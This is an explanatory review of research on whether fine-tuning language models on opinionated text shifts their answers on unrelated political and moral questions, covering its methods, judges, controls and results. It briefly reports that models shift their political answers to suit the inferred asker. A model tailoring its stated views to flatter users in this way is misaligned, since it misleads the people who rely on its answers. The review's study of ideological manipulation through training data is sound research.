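# Does fine-tuning a language model on opinionated text change its answers to other moral questions?

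## What fine-tuning does and what it means for a position to transfer

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies fine-tune models to write in a house style, to handle a specialist subject such as tax or personnel policy, or to express particular values. Some of these texts take sides, openly or through what they leave out. Since 2024 several research groups have reported that a model fine-tuned on one-sided writing about one subject also answers differently on subjects the writing never mentioned. The extent of these changes matters to anyone who wants to set a model's position on one issue without changing its others. Most of the evidence so far concerns left-right politics, and much less concerns ethics itself.

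### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly make small changes to the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, an essay on why AI assistants behave in human-like ways, describes this phase as learning to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue documents. If a user types a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because web pages contain both questions with answers and lists of questions. In *The Political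 Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) put political test questions to five base models and found that 42% of their responses on average were unusable, compared with 11% for 24 models that had also gone through later training.

That later training turns the base model into an assistant. For OLMo 2, whose makers released all of its training data, *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) lists about 27.5 terabytes of text for pretraining, then 1.4 gigabytes of tasks and answers in dialogue form, then roughly the same amount of data on which replies people prefer. The dialogue stage is still next-token prediction, on text laid out as requests and replies. An assistant therefore still predicts text, and Anthropic describes it as working by completing the "Assistant" turns of a dialogue.

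The fine-tuning experiments repeat this procedure on a very small scale. Researchers run their chosen examples through a finished model, called the starting model. For each example, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the desired text, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used between 50 and 200 examples, went through each set four times and updated the weights after every example, so a set of 200 produced 800 adjustments. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, going through them three times and updating the weights after each batch of 16, which comes to fewer than 200 adjustments.

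In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. If the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Neither method restricts an adjustment to one subject. The model uses the same weights to answer questions about chickens, prisons and taxes, and training adjusts them only to make the example text more probable. Training that makes a model's answers about chickens more critical may or may not change its answers about prisons, and only testing the model afterward can show whether it did.

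### Training on replies and training on documents

Suppose an animal charity wants a model that opposes factory farming. It could use instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of a user's request and the assistant's reply. In one pair, the user might ask whether cheap chicken is worth it, and the assistant might reply, "No. The price is low because the birds spend their lives in a shed too crowded to turn round in, and saving a little money cannot justify that." The training set would contain a few hundred such pairs.

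The charity could also use document training, also called synthetic document fine-tuning, and write articles and reports instead of conversations. One might be a story for an imaginary farming weekly: "Inspectors who visited four broiler sheds last month came away convinced that the birds' suffering outweighs any saving to shoppers." This text has no user or assistant. Training on it makes the model more likely to produce documents containing such a judgement, but the assistant's own replies may or may not take the same side. Instruction tuning does not depend on this transfer, because it trains the replies directly.

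Chen and colleagues assembled about 6,000 questions on six US political topics and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply to each, telling it to avoid open political labels. Rozado combined published writing with generated answers. He fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets from left-leaning magaz articles, books and generated answers, and another on a similar quantity from the right. The two copies moved to opposite sides on his tests. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can shift a model's political position, but it provides little evidence about transfer, because the snippets covered politics so broadly that they left hardly any untrained subject on which to test for it.

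### Stance, and the question of belief

A stance is the position that a model's answer takes on a disputed question. The term does not imply that the model believes what the answer states. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) goes further, stating that a model holds no beliefs or opinions and mirrors patterns from human language.

There is good evidence that a model's stance depends on the context in which it is asked a question. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 strongly partisan US survey questions to six models. When the models knew nothing about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43%. The effect looks far smaller in ordinary use. *What does ChatGPT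 say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a field test with 160 American users, reports preliminary figures in which ChatGPT's answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation toward the user's party when its memory of past conversations was on.

A fixed conviction should not swing like that, but people who have opinions also adjust them to suit their company, so the finding does not settle whether the model has convictions. Under constant conditions the answers are fairly steady. Rozado gave each test to each model ten times, varying the phrases around the questions, and the scores typically varied by about 8% between runs. That is steady enough for studying fine-tuning. A researcher can ask the model the same questions in the same way before and after training, and can interpret the difference in its answers the same way whether or not the model believes anything.

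Stance transfer is a change of stance on questions outside the training topic, in the direction of the training texts. If the charity's model gave more scattered answers about prisons, or moved toward whichever side the charity's supporters tend to oppose, that change would not count as stance transfer.

### Five distances

Questions outside the training topic can be closely or distantly related to it, and a result on closely related questions is weak evidence about more distant ones. The charity's model can illustrate five distances, the shortest of which does not count as transfer.

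The shortest distance a position can transfer is to a reworded question on the training topic. The training pairs were about cheap chicken, and the test question is whether supermarkets should stop selling eggs from caged hens. If the model's answer changes, it has learned more than the exact sentences in the training set.

Closely related issues, such as experiments on mice or the sale of fur, are a little further from the topic of the training texts. The same arguments apply with little change, since an objection to farming based on hens' pain also applies to experiments that hurt mice. Someone who reasoned consistently from the training texts would change their answers on these issues too, so such a change in a model is not evidence that its whole outlook has changed.

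The next group consists of issues on which people of the same outlook tend to agree, although no argument leads from one to the other. For the charity's model, examples might be a carbon tax or gun control. These positions are connected because the same people usually write in support of them. Ceron and colleagues sorted documents from OLMo 2's training data by political leaning and compared how the two sides treat the same subjects. On animal rights and food, the left-leaning documents focused on suffering and structural harm and promoted plant-based diets, while the right-leaning ones stressed personal responsibility, stewardship and market-based conservation. On climate, the left-leaning documents called for urgent, systemic change. In such pretraining data, opposition to factory farming and support for strong climate policy appear in the same sort of document. The explanation of transfer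 through personas (the kinds of speaker that a model's answers imply) starts from pairings like this one. Much of the published work tests transfer between issues connected in this way. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained models on immigration and tested them on guns.

Moral questions with no obvious link to the training text are hard to find. Whether to break a promise to a dying friend is a fair candidate, since neither the case against cages nor any party programme has much bearing on it. Few experiments have tested such questions. Graham and colleagues included moral reasoning among the subjects on which they tested models trained on economics, but they scored the answers on a left-right political scale, so the result reflects the answers' political leaning more than their ethics.

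The last kind of transfer is from stated views to behaviour, and it can occur even within the training topic. Suppose a farmer asks the charity's model for a business plan for a shed of 50,000 broilers. The farmer has not asked for an opinion, and the model may help, help badly or refuse. There is some reason to doubt that stated views predict such decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave leading models a Swiss policy questionnaire and then asked them to vote on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and with centrist parties on the referendums, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referendums. The comparison covered only eight models, and a vote in reply to a prompt is still a stated answer. The gap between an opinion about farming and a refusal to help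 a farmer may be larger than the gap between questionnaire answers and votes.

### Where the starting model already stands

In published tests on US political questions, the models that fine-tuning starts from usually come out left of centre. Rozado's 24 chat models came out on the left in most of his 11 tests, although most of them scored as moderate on one, the Nolan Test. Törnberg and Schimmel found the same lean in six more recent models, but its size depended heavily on the choice of questions. The answers were closer to Democrats' on 57 to 63% of a broad set of 1,540 questions, and on 75 to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones. Models also differ from one another. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%.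 Arya, a chatbot that the platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

Researchers disagree about which phase of training produces the lean. Ceron and colleagues found three to twelve times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the various parts of OLMo 2's training data. The model's positions closely matched those that dominate the data, and this was already true after pretraining. Rozado found that base models scored near the centre, which would suggest that the lean comes from later phases, but he calls the result inconclusive because the models answered so incoherently. Random answers also score near the centre on his tests. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly finds that a chat model's score near the centre mainly indicates a weak political signal, and that larger chat models tend toward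 the libertarian left.

Because of this lean, a model can shift well to the right and still give mostly left-leaning answers, or it can end up giving mostly right-leaning ones. The shift is the fine-tuned model's average stance score minus the starting model's, while the final position is the fine-tuned model's own score. On a standard set of US opinion questions, where higher scores are further left, Graham and colleagues' starting model scored 0.05. After training on right-leaning economics, it scored 0.01, still just left of zero. On some topics, Chen and colleagues' models trained on right-leaning text moved to the right of neutral and ended up further from it than they had started.

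The lean also complicates comparisons between training to the left and training to the right. A model that already gives left-leaning answers to nearly every question on a topic has little room to move further left, so a small leftward shift does not necessarily mean that left-leaning texts have less effect. Even balanced material can shift a model. Graham and colleagues wrote a balanced set of economics answers as a control, and the models they trained on it ended up to the right of the starting model, GPT-4.1.

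### Three views of what happens

Research results support three accounts of how fine-tuning a model on one side of an issue affects its answers on other issues. The first is that it shifts the model's whole outlook. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports such changes on political issues unrelated to the one used in training. The second is that the learned position affects only closely related issues, so the charity's model would oppose cages and perhaps fur, but answer as before on guns and promises. The third is that fine-tuning changes the answers without pushing them in a consistent direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training on sports team preferences changed a model's political ratings without moving them clearly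 to the left or the right.

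## How a change of stance is measured

To decide between these accounts, researchers have to turn a model's answers into numbers. Some let the model write freely and have a second model score the text. Others make it choose between two prepared answers, compare its choices with those of survey respondents, or give it a political questionnaire. Nearly all of these methods use a left-right scale, so a model whose answers became more tolerant of broken promises could get the same score as before.

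### Open questions and judge models

Open questions come closest to ordinary use, because the model can qualify its answer, argue both sides or decline. They also produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read. Most researchers therefore use a judge model, a language model that scores each reply using the question and a set of instructions.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label every reply as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. They counted these as −1, 0 and +1 and took the average:

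score = (−1 × left share) + (0 × neutral share) + (1 × right share)

The score is the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share. It ranges from −1 to +1, and a positive score is right-leaning. A shift can therefore range from −2 to +2.

The table applies the formula to Llama-2-7B after training on right-leaning answers about crime and guns.

| Test topic | Left | Neutral | Right | Score after training | Starting score | Shift (+ is rightward) |
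|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | .023 | .094 | .883 | +0.860 | −0.057 | +0.917 |
| Economy | .283 | .165 | .552 | +0.269 | −0.661 | +0.930 |
| Gender | .521 | .302 | .176 | −0.345 | −0.781 | +0.436 |
| Immigration | .408 | .204 | .388 | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.001 |

The score is the share of answers that lean right minus the share that lean left. On the economy, the fine-tuned model's shares were .552 and .283, which gives a score of +0.269. The starting model scored −0.661, so the score moved 0.93 to the right, and more answers now leaned right than left. On gender, the score moved 0.44 to the right, but 52% of answers still leaned left and only 18% leaned right.

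The model's answers shifted slightly more on the economy than on guns, the training topic, because its economy answers were much further left before fine-tuning and had more room to move. Its answers on guns moved 87% of the way to the right-hand end of the scale, and its answers on the economy moved 56%.

On immigration, the average score did not change, but the share of neutral answers rose from 2% to 20%, while the left and right shares fell by almost equal amounts. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that training had no effect. If fine-tuning merely disturbs a model's answers, we would expect changes of this kind, so a study needs to report the shares as well.

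The scores also depend on how Chen and colleagues asked the questions. They told the model to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", whether right, left or neutral, and to state its position clearly. The starting score of −0.06 on guns comes from 52% left-leaning and 46% right-leaning replies, with hardly any neutral ones. A user who asked the same question without that instruction might get a more guarded answer.

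Graham and colleagues used a finer scale that runs the other way. Their judge, GPT-4.1, gave each reply a whole number from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 100 (strongly left-leaning), which they divided by 100. They put each question to each model five times and averaged the scores:

shift on a question = fine-tuned model's average score − starting model's average score

A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is a shift of 0.15 to the right. The shifts were then averaged over all the questions on a subject.

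A 100-point scale can pick up changes too small to alter a three-way label. But the judge was told to look for implicit signals, such as an emphasis on individuals or on systems, even in replies that never mention politics. A model that started explaining everything through incentives could therefore score further right without taking a recognisable political position.

### How far judges agree

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of three people who knew American politics. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70, 0.71 and 0.73 for the three people. Two other models did about as well, with 0.82 for Llama-2-70B and 0.68 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

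GPT-4 labels neutral replies less reliably than these figures suggest. On a measure that combines missed labels and false ones, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 against one human annotator for left-leaning replies, 0.85 for right-leaning ones and 0.42 for neutral ones. These replies were training texts that GPT-4 had written to lean one way, so a fine-tuned model's own answers may be harder to label.

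GPT-4 also mislabelled some of the training texts. It labelled 98% of the left-leaning answers about gender correctly, but only 43% of the right-leaning ones, and it called most of the other right-leaning answers neutral. A model that reproduced the right-leaning answers perfectly would score only about +0.35, so the scale probably understates rightward shifts on gender.

Graham and colleagues had three more judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rescore the replies of the economics-trained models. The average shifts calculated from each judge's scores, for each model and subject, correlated with those from GPT-4.1's scores at 0.98 to 0.99. They had the same direction in 97 to 99% of the cases where GPT-4.1's scores showed a significant shift. These correlations are higher than Chen and colleagues' kappas partly because they compare averages, in which errors on single replies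 cancel out.

The shifts exist and have the same direction whichever judge is used, but their size varies. GPT-4o's ratings gave an average shift of 0.14 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.24 to the left after left-leaning training. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings gave 0.21 and 0.15, so whether left-leaning or right-leaning texts have the stronger effect depends on the judge. All four judges are language models, though, and could share a slant.

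Comparisons of judge models with human raters give mixed results. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), on 200 free-text answers, the judge models' scores correlated with one another at 0.79, and the human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.77. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between the average score of three judges and that of three people. That comparison used 100 replies from the condition in which the judges agreed least.

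The closest evidence for moral questions comes from *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), in which two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated 100 replies on a five-point scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same rating as one student in 80% of cases and as the other in 62%, while the students matched each other in 56%. GPT-4.1 did at least as well as a second person would have, but the students often differed by a point, so a small change in the rating of a single answer means little.

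A judge can also be biased. When Khetan and Khetan gave three judges a deliberately balanced answer, the judges did not place it at the centre of the scale. Subtracting the starting model's score from the fine-tuned model's removes a constant bias, but not one that affects only one side of the scale, as GPT-4's does on gender.

### Forced choices

A forced-choice test doesn't need a judge to score the model's answers. Graham and colleagues turned questions from their open test into 159 pairs of short answers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The model had to reply with a single letter, and a program counted the letters. Someone still has to label each answer as left- or right-leaning, and the researchers did this themselves. Six models from six companies labeled the answer options without seeing the researchers' labels, and matched them on 92% of the options.

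The order of the answers affected the results a good deal. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 78% of the time when that answer came first and 61% when it came second. After training on right-leaning economics, these figures fell to 62% and 23%. The right-leaning answer always came first in the original test, so the shift appeared to be 38 percentage points. Averaging over both orders reduced it to 27.

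The format also hides neutrality, because a model that would normally present both sides has to pick one. The letter it picks doesn't show the model's reasons or how many reservations it would have added.

### Public opinion surveys

Surveys allow researchers to compare a model's answers with people's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they measured the probability that a model gives to each answer letter, excluding refusals. They then compared this distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

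The comparison takes the order of the options into account. If a question has four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all", neighboring options are 1 apart and the two ends are 3 apart. The distance between the model and a group is the smallest average distance answers must move to turn one distribution of answers into the other (the Wasserstein distance). The agreement score is 1 minus a third of that distance. If everyone in the group answered "a great deal" and the model put all its probability on the next option, agreement would be 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

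Graham and colleagues summarized the results as one number, agreement with Democrats minus agreement with Republicans. This number can move toward one party without the model agreeing more with that party's voters. After left-leaning training, it moved left even though the model agreed less with both parties' voters, because agreement with Republicans fell more. After right-leaning economics training, by contrast, agreement with Republicans rose from 0.66 to 0.70, while agreement with Democrats stayed at 0.71.

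OpinionQA covers only the United States. Also, the probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice letter may not match what it would write in reply to an open question.

### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements. The respondent must agree or disagree with each one, mildly or strongly, and there is no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) classes 14 of the statements as being about the economy, 18 about personal social values, 12 about wider society, seven about the respondent's country and the world, six about sex and five about religion. Some are moral questions in the ordinary sense, such as whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral.

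The test uses a weighted sum of the answers to place the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. It can therefore distinguish a change in views on taxes from a change in views on authority, which a single left-right score cannot. Zhang and colleagues added a 29-statement test from the website IDRlabs that scores how closely the answers match each of more than ten ideologies.

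The Political Compass Test keeps only a very simple record of each answer. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used it for millions of replies in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* because it is efficient and consistent, but they acknowledge that fixed options leave out much of what an open answer contains. The test also can't record a shift past the end of its scale. Graham and colleagues' starting model already scored −8.38 on the economic axis, and training on left-leaning economics took it to −10, the leftmost score. Results can also depend on the wording of the prompt, and Faulborn et al. (2025) found that the test exaggerates the political lean of some models.

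### Breadth and amplification

Graham and colleagues use breadth to measure how widely a change of stance spreads. They define it as the range of subjects outside the training topic on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. They tested ten subjects with some ideological content, including criminal justice, health and moral reasoning, and eight everyday ones, such as food and leisure. For each subject, they drew 10,000 random samples from its questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the average shift in each sample. They counted a subject towards breadth if the middle 95% of those averages excluded zero.

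Breadth counts the subjects on which a model's answers shifted significantly, but it doesn't measure how large the shifts were. The model trained on balanced economics answers shifted significantly on all ten ideological subjects, although the average shift was only 0.05. Breadth also depends on which subjects the researchers thought to test.

Amplification measures what training adds to prompting:

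amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

For the few-shot prompting, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the starting model's prompt and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws of examples. They kept the instruction to cover all topics because without it the prompted model's answers shifted less, which made fine-tuning look more powerful. The comparison is still uneven, since the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples and each prompt contained five.

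Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics text moved answers about the environment 0.22 to the right, and prompting moved them 0.11 in the same direction, so the amplification was 0.11. On criminal justice, fine-tuning moved the answers 0.31 to the right, but prompting moved them 0.11 to the left. Subtracting the prompting shift from the fine-tuning shift gives an amplification of 0.42, even though prompting produced no rightward shift to amplify.

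### Controls

Opinionated training texts have a subject, a typical length and a tone as well as a position, and any of these might change a fine-tuned model's score. A sound study needs controls that separate the effect of the position from the effects of the other three.

Matched training sets help isolate the effect of the position a text takes. Graham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 economics questions from the left, from the right and in a balanced way, all in the same dry academic prose. Features the sets share should affect the resulting models alike, so a gap between the left-trained and right-trained models must come from differences between the answers, mainly in position but possibly also in vocabulary.

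The balanced set shows roughly how much the subject and style alone change a model's answers. On criminal justice, the model trained on it was 0.11 to the right of GPT-4.1, and the model trained on right-leaning answers was 0.32 to the right. Without the balanced model, the whole 0.32 would appear to be the effect of right-leaning arguments.

Questions with no ideological content help show whether a judge is scoring a change in tone as a change in stance. Graham and colleagues used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. On these questions, the economics models' scores moved by 0.05 or less on the left-right scale. The same questions revealed a problem with another scale, which runs from scientific to credulous. A model trained on accurate food-safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine moved 0.48 toward credulous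 on health questions, but it also moved 0.27 on the neutral ones, so much of its apparent credulity may have been tone.

Asking a model each question several times averages out the randomness in its replies. Training is also partly random, so a second run on the same texts could produce a somewhat different model. Graham and colleagues trained one GPT-4.1 model on each set of texts, so their margins of error reflect the choice of questions but not differences between training runs.

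Using several judges protects against the habits of any one of them, especially when a judge is related to the model under test or to the model that wrote the training texts. Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge copies of itself, so the rescoring by other companies' models is important. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 both write the training answers and judge the results, so it might have recognised its own partisan phrases. To check, they gave their models the Political Compass statements and had Claude 3 Sonnet score the replies. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used more checks. Its main judge came from a company whose models were not under test, and a second judge rescored everything. Both judges also rescored some answers with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores.

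Finally, the training texts must not cover the test topics. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to remove any training question that touched on one of the other five topics. The filter checked only the questions, so an answer about guns that mentioned poverty could have stayed in the set. Graham and colleagues banned parties, politicians and culture-war subjects from their economics answers, searched the texts for keywords and read every answer themselves. They also took a pair of training sets from think-tank websites. The left-leaning set included questions about criminal justice, which was also a test subject, so a shift on that subject is weak evidence of transfer.

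## The view that training on one issue shifts a whole outlook

On this view, a model trained to argue one side of an issue also answers other questions as people on that side usually do. A model trained to defend gun ownership would also favour low taxes and strict immigration rules, and it might judge a moral dilemma more as a conservative would. To support this view, an experiment must show that the model's answers on many other subjects shift toward the side it was trained to argue, and that they shift more than they do after training on neutral texts about the original issue.

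### Six partisan topics

Chen and colleagues ran the first systematic test. Their six topics were crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. For each topic they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers, and did the same with GPT-3.5. They tested each of the resulting 24 models on its own topic and on the other five.

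The table shows shifts on untrained topics only, calculated from the study's shares of left-leaning and right-leaning answers. The largest possible shift is 2.

| Model | Training answers | Average shift on untrained topics | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Left-leaning | 0.4 left | 0.1 to 0.8 left |
| Llama-2-7B | Right-leaning | 0.5 right | 0.2 left to 1.3 right |
| GPT-3.5 | Left-leaning | 0.3 left | 0.1 to 0.8 left |
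| GPT-3.5 | Right-leaning | 1.2 right | 0.7 to 1.6 right |

Of the 120 scores on untrained topics, 117 moved in the direction of the training answers. Some of these changes were large. Before fine-tuning, 57% of GPT-3.5's answers about science leaned left and 5% leaned right. After training on right-leaning answers about race, 6% of its science answers leaned left and 41% leaned right, with the rest neutral.

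All three exceptions came from copies of Llama-2-7B trained on right-leaning answers. Training on guns left the average score on immigration unchanged. Training on immigration moved answers about guns 0.2 to the left and answers about science slightly to the left, but it still moved answers about the economy, gender and race to the right.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is easier to shift than Llama-2-7B. After right-leaning training, GPT-3.5 moved more than twice as far as Llama-2-7B on untrained topics. After left-leaning training it moved slightly less, probably because it started further left on five of the six topics and had less room to move. They also tested GPT-2-XL and Llama-2-13B, and infer that larger models are more susceptible. That inference is weaker, because Llama-2-13B shifted less than the smaller Llama-2-7B, and GPT-3.5 differs from the Llama models in much more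 than size.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models on the Political Compass statements, in case GPT-4 was only recognising partisan phrases, and scored the answers in two ways. Under the test's own scoring, left-leaning training moved both models toward the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them toward the authoritarian right, whatever the training topic. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 between 0.63 and 0.89 to the right. It moved Llama-2-7B only between 0.03 and 0.34, with the smallest shift coming from training on answers about race.

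The rightward transfer in GPT-3.5 held up under a different judge and different questions, but much of Llama-2-7B's did not. The check isn't purely a test of transfer, because some of the 62 statements concern the economy, sex or other subjects the models had trained on.

These experiments may also be weak evidence about questions that nobody regards as political. All six topics divide American voters along party lines. GPT-4 wrote the training answers under an instruction to make the side recognisable, and the test prompt instructed each model to take a distinct political position. A model could therefore produce these results just by learning to give the right-leaning answer whenever someone asks for a political opinion. That would still be a real change, and Zhang and colleagues report similar transfer between political topics.

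### Economics answers without a party

Graham and colleagues used training texts whose political leaning is much harder to see. One of their 200 economics questions is about what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer is to tax consumption at low rates, because taxes on capital discourage investment and encourage avoidance. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth, because these are concentrated among the rich and better enforcement can limit avoidance. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. An economist could defend any of the three. All three sets of answers passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data.

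Claude Opus 4 wrote the training answers from descriptions of two schools of economics, one associated with Milton Friedman and the other with Joseph Stiglitz and Thomas Piketty. GPT-4.1 was trained only on the questions and answers, not the descriptions, so it had to learn any common position from the answers.

Graham and colleagues then tested the models on about 500 prompts, on subjects from criminal justice to technology habits. In their main comparison, right-leaning training moved answers on subjects other than economics an average of 0.186 to the right on the 0-to-1 scale, and left-leaning training moved them 0.168 to the left. In their more detailed figures, both averages were about 0.20 for the ten subjects with some ideological content. The table shows some of these subjects, then two everyday ones and the neutral control.

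| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.32 right | 0.20 left | 0.11 right |
| Environment | 0.25 right | 0.17 left | 0.10 right |
| History before 1900 | 0.20 right | 0.23 left | 0.05 right |
| Health and medicine | 0.17 right | 0.23 left | 0.05 right |
| Moral reasoning | 0.15 right | 0.16 left | 0.03 right |
| Consumer preferences | 0.18 right | 0.16 left | 0.01 right |
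| Food and drink | 0.11 right | 0.14 left | 0.01 right |
| Puzzles, hobbies and practical skills | 0.02 right | 0.05 left | 0.00 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.58 on the ten ideological subjects, slightly left of the neutral point at 0.50. Right-leaning training moved the average across the neutral point to about 0.38, and left-leaning training raised it to about 0.77.

Both models shifted significantly on all ten ideological subjects. The right-leaning model also shifted on all eight everyday subjects, and the left-leaning model on seven of them. Answers about jigsaw puzzles and similar matters hardly changed. Training did not damage the models in any general way. GPT-4.1 solved 94.6% of a standard set of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning, and the two economics models solved 94.1% and 94.5%.

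Training on the balanced set also moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with the starting model. The model may instead have learned to give both sides more equal weight, which would bring a left-leaning model closer to the middle. Its new average of about 0.53 fits that explanation. Relative to the balanced model, training on right-leaning arguments moved the answers about 0.15 to the right, while training on left-leaning arguments moved them about 0.25 to the left.

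Fine-tuning on opinionated text can also shift answers that don't involve an opinion. Graham and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. The model chose options such as right, clockwise and starboard 47% of the time, compared with 54% after training on right-leaning economics and 42% after training on left-leaning economics. The training answers avoided party labels, so the model seems to have linked their content to the word "right" on its own. Choices between east and west did not change, and Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words. Some of the shifts on other subjects could have a similar cause.

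### Country music, office rules and think tanks

Economics is a political subject even in dry prose, so Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about musical taste. In one set the answers favour country music, and in the other they favour pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set mentions a party, a politician or a policy.

Training on the country set moved answers on the ten ideological subjects an average of 0.22 to the right, slightly more than training on the economics answers had. The shift was 0.30 on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment. Training on the other set moved answers 0.15 to the left. No argument covers both a preference for Johnny Cash and a view on prisons, so the model must have learned the connection from its original training text, where such preferences and views appear together.

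But the answers contain more than a choice of genre. One of the country answers recommends songs with real instruments and lyrics that aren't filthy, which is as much a cultural complaint as a musical preference. Graham and colleagues checked their labels by having the six models that labelled the forced-choice options rate these answers blind as well. The raters often called an answer neutral, but when they chose a side they agreed with the label 91% of the time. This confirms that language models associate the answers with left and right, but it doesn't show that human readers would.

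Two other sets resemble work that a company might commission. One contains 62 questions about business finance, such as whether to fund an acquisition with bonds or a bank loan. Its right-leaning version moved answers on other subjects 0.135 to the right, and its left-leaning version moved them 0.131 to the left, about three-quarters of the effect of the main economics sets. The balanced version shifted them by an average of about 0.01. The finance set is therefore the study's clearest evidence that the transfer comes from the side the answers take rather than from their subject.

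The second set consists of 50 answers from an imaginary personnel consultant. Asked what it means that women leave a company at higher rates than men, the consultant replies that the company has a systemic problem and recommends an audit of pay and promotion. Training on these answers moved the model's answers on other subjects 0.152 to the left, 90% of the shift from training on left-leaning economics. The size of the shift is less surprising given that several of the consultant's answers deal with pronouns, discrimination and fairness between groups, on which American parties disagree. A firm that wanted only a tactful personnel assistant could still get a model that gives more left-leaning answers on other subjects.

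Claude models wrote all of these answers, so some quirk of their style might have caused the transfer. To test this, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on human-written text. They took 147 answers from the websites of the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. The first set moved answers across the ten subjects 0.07 to the right, and the second moved them 0.11 to the left. The right-leaning set dealt with taxes and economic policy, yet its largest effect was on the environment, where answers moved 0.14 to the right. The two sets are not matched in size or subject, but the results show that the transfer does not depend on machine-written text.

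The tone of the answers also matters, since the same economics arguments had a weaker effect in an ordinary chatbot style.

### The shift on moral questions

The moral reasoning result is the most relevant to whether political training changes moral answers. Training on right-leaning economics moved these answers 0.15 to the right (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.22), and training on left-leaning economics moved them 0.16 to the left (0.12 to 0.21). Training on the balanced answers moved them 0.03 to the right (0.01 to 0.05). None of the intervals includes zero.

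GPT-4.1's answers on this subject started at 0.55, so they ended at about 0.40 after right-leaning training and 0.71 after left-leaning training. The two trained models ended roughly 0.31 apart, though their training differed only in the answers to technical questions about taxes, trade and regulation.

The forced-choice test, which has no judge model, gave similar results. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning answer on its 20 moral items 72% of the time. This rose to 88% after training on left-leaning economics answers, and fell to 47% after balanced ones and 35% after right-leaning ones. Training on answers that took no side therefore produced 25 points of the 37-point fall seen after right-leaning training, so the right-leaning arguments account for only the other 12 points.

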